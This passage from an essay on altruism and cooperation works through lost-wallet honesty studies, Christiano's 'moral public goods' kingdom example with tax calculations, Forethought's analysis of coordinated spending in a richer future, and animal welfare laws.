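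*Response to nostalgebraist*, an online essay on morality without objective moral facts, describes how companies with no affection for each other work together. They write detailed contracts, put money in escrow, inspect each other's audited accounts, and ask whether a possible partner has dealt fairly with others. None of this requires anyone to think that generosity is good in itself.

Most of us are probably better off among 8 billion people than we would be among 800 million, because more people means more inventions, more specialists and more customers. If it were bad for us to share the world with people who don't share our aims, each new stranger would make our lives a little worse instead.

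Critics reply that this works only because most of those people are not ruthless. If everyone stole, lied and killed whenever they were confident of getting away with it, there could never be enough police to stop them, and every delivery driver would need a guard. Fraudsters can make a living partly because their victims are used to dealing with honest people. *Response to nostalgebraist* also concedes that contracts can't fully replace real concern, since partners who rely on contracts need their lawyers every time something changes.

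The two sides disagree most about what people do when nobody will find out. Giving some weight to strangers' wellbeing does surprisingly little to prevent theft in that situation. Suppose Claire finds an envelope containing $100 that belongs to someone as well off as she is. If she gives his wellbeing a weight of 0.1 relative to her own, she counts his loss as only $10, so she gains by keeping the money. Even with a weight of 0.9 she would keep it, unless losing money is more upsetting than finding it is pleasant. If people maximised a weighted total of wellbeing, with more weight on themselves, most would steal from their equals whenever it was safe.

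In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other places in 40 countries, and recorded whether the employee who received each wallet emailed its owner. About 40% did so when the wallet contained no money, and 51% when it contained about $13. In three countries the researchers also tried wallets with about $94, and the figure rose to 72%. Employees who cared only about money should have been less likely to email the owner when there was more to keep.

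They were also more likely to write to the owner if the wallet contained a key, which was valuable only to him, so some of them were probably thinking of him. But the effect of the money suggests that people also dislike seeing themselves as thieves. The employees might have worried that a colleague was watching, and we don't know how they would have behaved if the wallet had held $10,000.

This evidence favours the critics on one point. Markets can work without kind bakers, but they work much better when most people aren't constantly looking for a safe chance to cheat. For someone like Joseph, honesty also has to be far more widespread than generosity, because a single thief among a hundred people could take his savings, whereas his daughter's malaria treatment could be paid for even if only one of them were generous.

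Trade lets honest strangers do each other a great deal of good without caring much about each other, but it helps people in proportion to what they can pay. A baker with one loaf left will sell it for $2 to a rich man who wants to feed the ducks rather than to a hungry man who has only 50 cents. A dollar is worth the same to the baker whoever spends it, but it does about 86 times as much good for Joseph as for Claire, so the market in effect gives Claire's wellbeing about 86 times the weight of Joseph's.

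### Paying only if everyone pays

Joseph might also get help from people who would never send him a dollar on their own. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together, so he gives each peasant one millionth of the weight he gives himself.

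No noble will give anything on his own. A coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does him, but he cares about a peasant's wellbeing only a millionth as much as his own, so he values the gift at 10,000 × 0.000001, or 0.01 coins. Now suppose the king proposes to take a coin from each of the thousand nobles and give the money to the peasants. Each noble would lose one coin, but he values the peasants' gain at 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 coins, so he will vote for the tax.

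Relieving poverty is a moral public good in this kingdom, because all the nobles value it a little but none would pay for it alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman.

We can also work out how high a tax the nobles would want. Say that a peasant earns 1 coin and a noble 10,000. If the nobles pay a share *t* of their incomes, each peasant gets an extra 10*t* coins, and each noble's score is

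log[10,000(1 − *t*)] + log(1 + 10*t*).

This is highest when *t* is 0.45. The table compares this tax with the alternatives from the point of view of one noble:

| | The noble keeps | Each peasant has | The noble's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 10,000 | 1 | 9.21 |
| He alone gives 45% | 5,500 | 1.0045 | 8.62 |
| Every noble pays 45% | 5,500 | 5.5 | 10.32 |
| Every noble pays 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 9.21 |
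| Every other noble pays 45% | 10,000 | 5.4955 | 10.91 |

In this simplified version, the nobles' favourite tax rate is half the 90% that Christiano says they prefer, and it leaves them as a group with the same total income as the peasants. At 90%, they are no better satisfied than with no tax. A formula in the comments on *Moral public goods* also gives 90% as the upper limit.

The last row shows why the nobles need a king. Each noble would most like all the others to pay while he keeps his own money. If payment were voluntary, each would keep his money and the peasants would get nothing.

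The result depends on how much the nobles care about one another. If each noble also cares about the nobles as a group as much as about himself, his preferred tax rate falls from 45% to about 27%, because he takes their losses into account too. If he cares ten times as much about the nobles as a group as about the peasants as a group, he will oppose any tax.

Taxation divides the concern Claire needs for Joseph by the number of people who pay. If a million people with her income each contribute a dollar, she has a reason to vote for the scheme as long as her weight on Joseph is above about one part in 86 million, leaving aside any concern for the other taxpayers. To give alone, she needs a weight of 1.2%. Anyone whose weight falls between these two figures would sincerely support foreign aid but never donate to it.

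### Does this describe real voters?

The economist David Friedman has argued that a hungry man doesn't need the state if most people want him fed, because someone kind will give him a meal anyway. Christiano's kingdom is a counterexample, since all the nobles want the peasants to have more but none of them will give. A reader of *Moral public goods* replies that some real people are more altruistic than others. If the average voter supports food aid, the most generous quarter of people may care enough to pay for it themselves, perhaps through a club.

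Charities do work roughly like this, so the reply is partly persuasive. But the most generous people would have to care enormously more than the average voter to make up for everyone else. They would also have to pay other people's share on top of their own.

Another reader makes a more damaging objection. If people saw world poverty as a problem they could solve together, they would press their governments for a treaty, as they have on pollution and weapons. Since they mostly don't, perhaps they donate to feel or look like good people. The closest thing to a treaty is the United Nations' 1970 target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, which most of them have never met.

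Defenders of Christiano's view can point out that countries often miss their climate targets too, even though people care about floods, because governments find it hard to cooperate without a world government to tax them. This is a fair answer, but low aid is still some evidence that voters care little about foreigners, or care much more about compatriots. The second explanation is consistent with the survey in which people divided money between strangers at home and abroad.

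Christiano also uses the idea to explain why no single weight fits the way people give. Suppose Claire's weight on each stranger is 0.012, just enough for her to give Joseph something. With 8 billion people in the world, everyone else together then matters about 100 million times as much to her as she does, so she ought to happily sacrifice her whole future to make everyone else's life very slightly better. If she instead cares about herself as much as about everyone else put together, her weight on each stranger is one 8-billionth, and sending Joseph a dollar would be absurd.

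Unlike either version of Claire, most people care a lot about themselves and still give a little. Christiano suggests that they think of a donation as their share of a joint project, like chipping in for a local park. Their money is too little to make a noticeable difference to the park, but they want the park to exist and think that people who want it should contribute.

One commenter objects that Christiano's argument counts only against total utilitarianism, not against consequentialism in general. The objection is right because the dilemma assumes that Claire's concern grows in proportion to the number of people affected. If she cares only slightly more about 8 billion people than about ten, as research on scope insensitivity suggests, she can give a little to Joseph without wanting to sacrifice herself for the world. But then her concern for Joseph depends on how many other people she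 is thinking about, so she still doesn't give his wellbeing a fixed weight.

### When many people care a little

Forethought's paper, by William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, applies Christiano's idea to a much richer future. In one example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, or $10,000 each. They can spend it on basic needs, on a luxury that only the buyer values, or on something everyone values, such as creating happy communities. The benefit of each extra dollar falls for basic needs but not for the other two. A person values a dollar spent on her own luxury 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

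| | Basic needs | Private luxuries | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people decide separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people decide together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When they decide together, each dollar a person gives up is matched by a dollar from everybody else, so it buys $10 billion of the shared good. That is twice the $5 billion she values as much as a dollar of her own luxury, so she now prefers the shared good. Almost all the money moves to the shared good, even though nobody has become less selfish.

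If this is right, how much people care about strangers may matter less than we would think, as long as they care somewhat and can act together. Which shared goods they have in mind would matter more. Forethought warns that people might agree on something worthless or harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

Acting together is difficult without a government. Forethought considers contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar of the shared good at one cent, and each signer will pay a dollar if at least 900 sign. A successful contract is worth at least $9 to each of them, but everyone would rather benefit without signing. Forethought calculates that if they all sign with the same probability, and nobody can do better by changing it, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who each value the shared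 good much less, the contract can offer $900 of value for each dollar and still have only a 0.001% chance of success. If the contract took effect only when everyone signed, nobody would be tempted to leave it to others, but one stubborn or careless person could block it.

This is why Forethought favours spreading power widely and letting governments tax people to fund things they vote for. It admits that taxation also forces people to pay for things they don't value.

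The result depends on people responding to the lower price of the shared good, and Forethought acknowledges that they often don't. People who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give up much of their own spending. They behave more as if they set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes, whatever it will buy. If Claire's share is 1%, she will spend 1% on the shared good whether a million other people match each dollar or nobody does. Coordination then doesn't increase spending on the shared good.

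This seems to be the most serious objection, because it rests on how people behave now. But people usually decide individually what to donate, and they may think differently when they vote on what everybody must pay. Neither the nobles nor Forethought's example shows how differently.

Joseph also has to worry that people may prefer to cooperate with a smaller group that shares more of their values than with a larger one that shares only one. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a benefit to her nation 100 times as much as the same spending on the universal good. She would rather join a billion compatriots in a national project than 10 billion people in a global one, because 100 × 1 billion is more than 10 billion. So Claire's fellow citizens could coordinate perfectly and still spend the money on opera houses at home.

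### Would richer people do more for strangers?

Much of this debate concerns what people would do if AI made them enormously rich. Pessimists expect them to keep spending on themselves. Americans are many times richer than their ancestors, but in 2019 the median household devoted only about 3% of its spending to gifts and charity.

The formula for giving predicts that growth won't change whether people give if it raises everyone's income by the same proportion. If Claire's and Joseph's incomes both rise tenfold, the ratio between them is still 86, and she still needs to put a weight of 1.2% on his wellbeing before she gives. Joseph gains a great deal, but only from the growth itself. If only Claire's income rises tenfold, her threshold falls to 0.12%. As the gap widens, anyone who cares about him even slightly should eventually start to give.

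Optimists say that selfish wants will run out. A person can eat only so many dinners, but the number of people she could help is almost unlimited. Once she has everything she wants for herself, even a faint wish to help others will determine where the rest of her money goes.

But some selfish wants grow with the money available. Ten neighbours who each want the house with the best view will still compete for it if they all become ten times as rich, and someone who wants to be richer than her neighbours can always use more money. Forethought suggests that people in the distant future might want to run as many simulations of themselves as they can afford. The record so far supports the pessimists, though nobody has been rich enough to test whether ordinary wants run out at the levels of wealth optimists have in mind.

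If people's wants do run out, the distribution of wealth affects how much they give away. Suppose everyone wants $1 million for themselves and would give away anything above that. A thousand people with $1 million each would give nothing, while one person with $1 billion would give away $999 million. More generally, Forethought finds that spreading wealth widely can reduce spending on shared goods when people can't coordinate. This is a poor argument for giving everything to one person, because strangers would then depend entirely on that person's idea of what is good for them.

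### Those who have nothing to offer

Animals are a hard case for the view that wealth or trade will protect the weak. Many people say they dislike causing animals to suffer, but most of them eat meat, and they bought more of it as they became richer and could afford it. Forethought notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that it slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025.

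Chickens can't bargain, and people's reluctance to cause harm does little to protect them, since the person who eats a chicken seldom sees it alive and pays somebody else to kill it. A chicken's wellbeing depends almost entirely on how much people care about it and what people would have to give up to act on that concern.

Whether people act on their concern for others can depend more on the price than on how much they care. Suppose Claire would pay up to 50 cents more for a meal if no chicken had to suffer for it. She will always buy chicken if an equally tasty substitute costs a dollar more, and always buy the substitute if it costs only 40 cents more, although she cares about chickens equally in both cases. Technology might remove the conflict between what people want to eat and what is good for animals, but it could also create new conflicts. For example, people would have a motive to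 build machines that suffer if doing so turned out to be more profitable. Forethought adds that designers could make digital minds that never complain about how people use them.

Laws can improve animal welfare even when shoppers don't choose to pay for it. In 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved a measure to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, along with some pork and veal from closely confined animals. At the time, most eggs sold in the United States came from caged hens. Some voters may not have expected to pay more, but the result is what we would expect if many people see animal welfare as a moral public good, one they are willing to pay for if everyone else has to pay as well.

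Joseph is in a better position than a chicken, because he can sell his coffee, join a union or perhaps move to a richer country. But he has no vote in Claire's country, even though it decides how much aid to send him, what tariff to put on his coffee and whether to let him in. Carlsmith observes that if agents who are entirely indifferent to you hold nearly all the power, it's no surprise if they treat you badly. Most of the people with power over Joseph care about him at least a little. A voter who would never give him a dollar may still support a cheap vaccine programme, though she may also support the tariff if she grows coffee herself.
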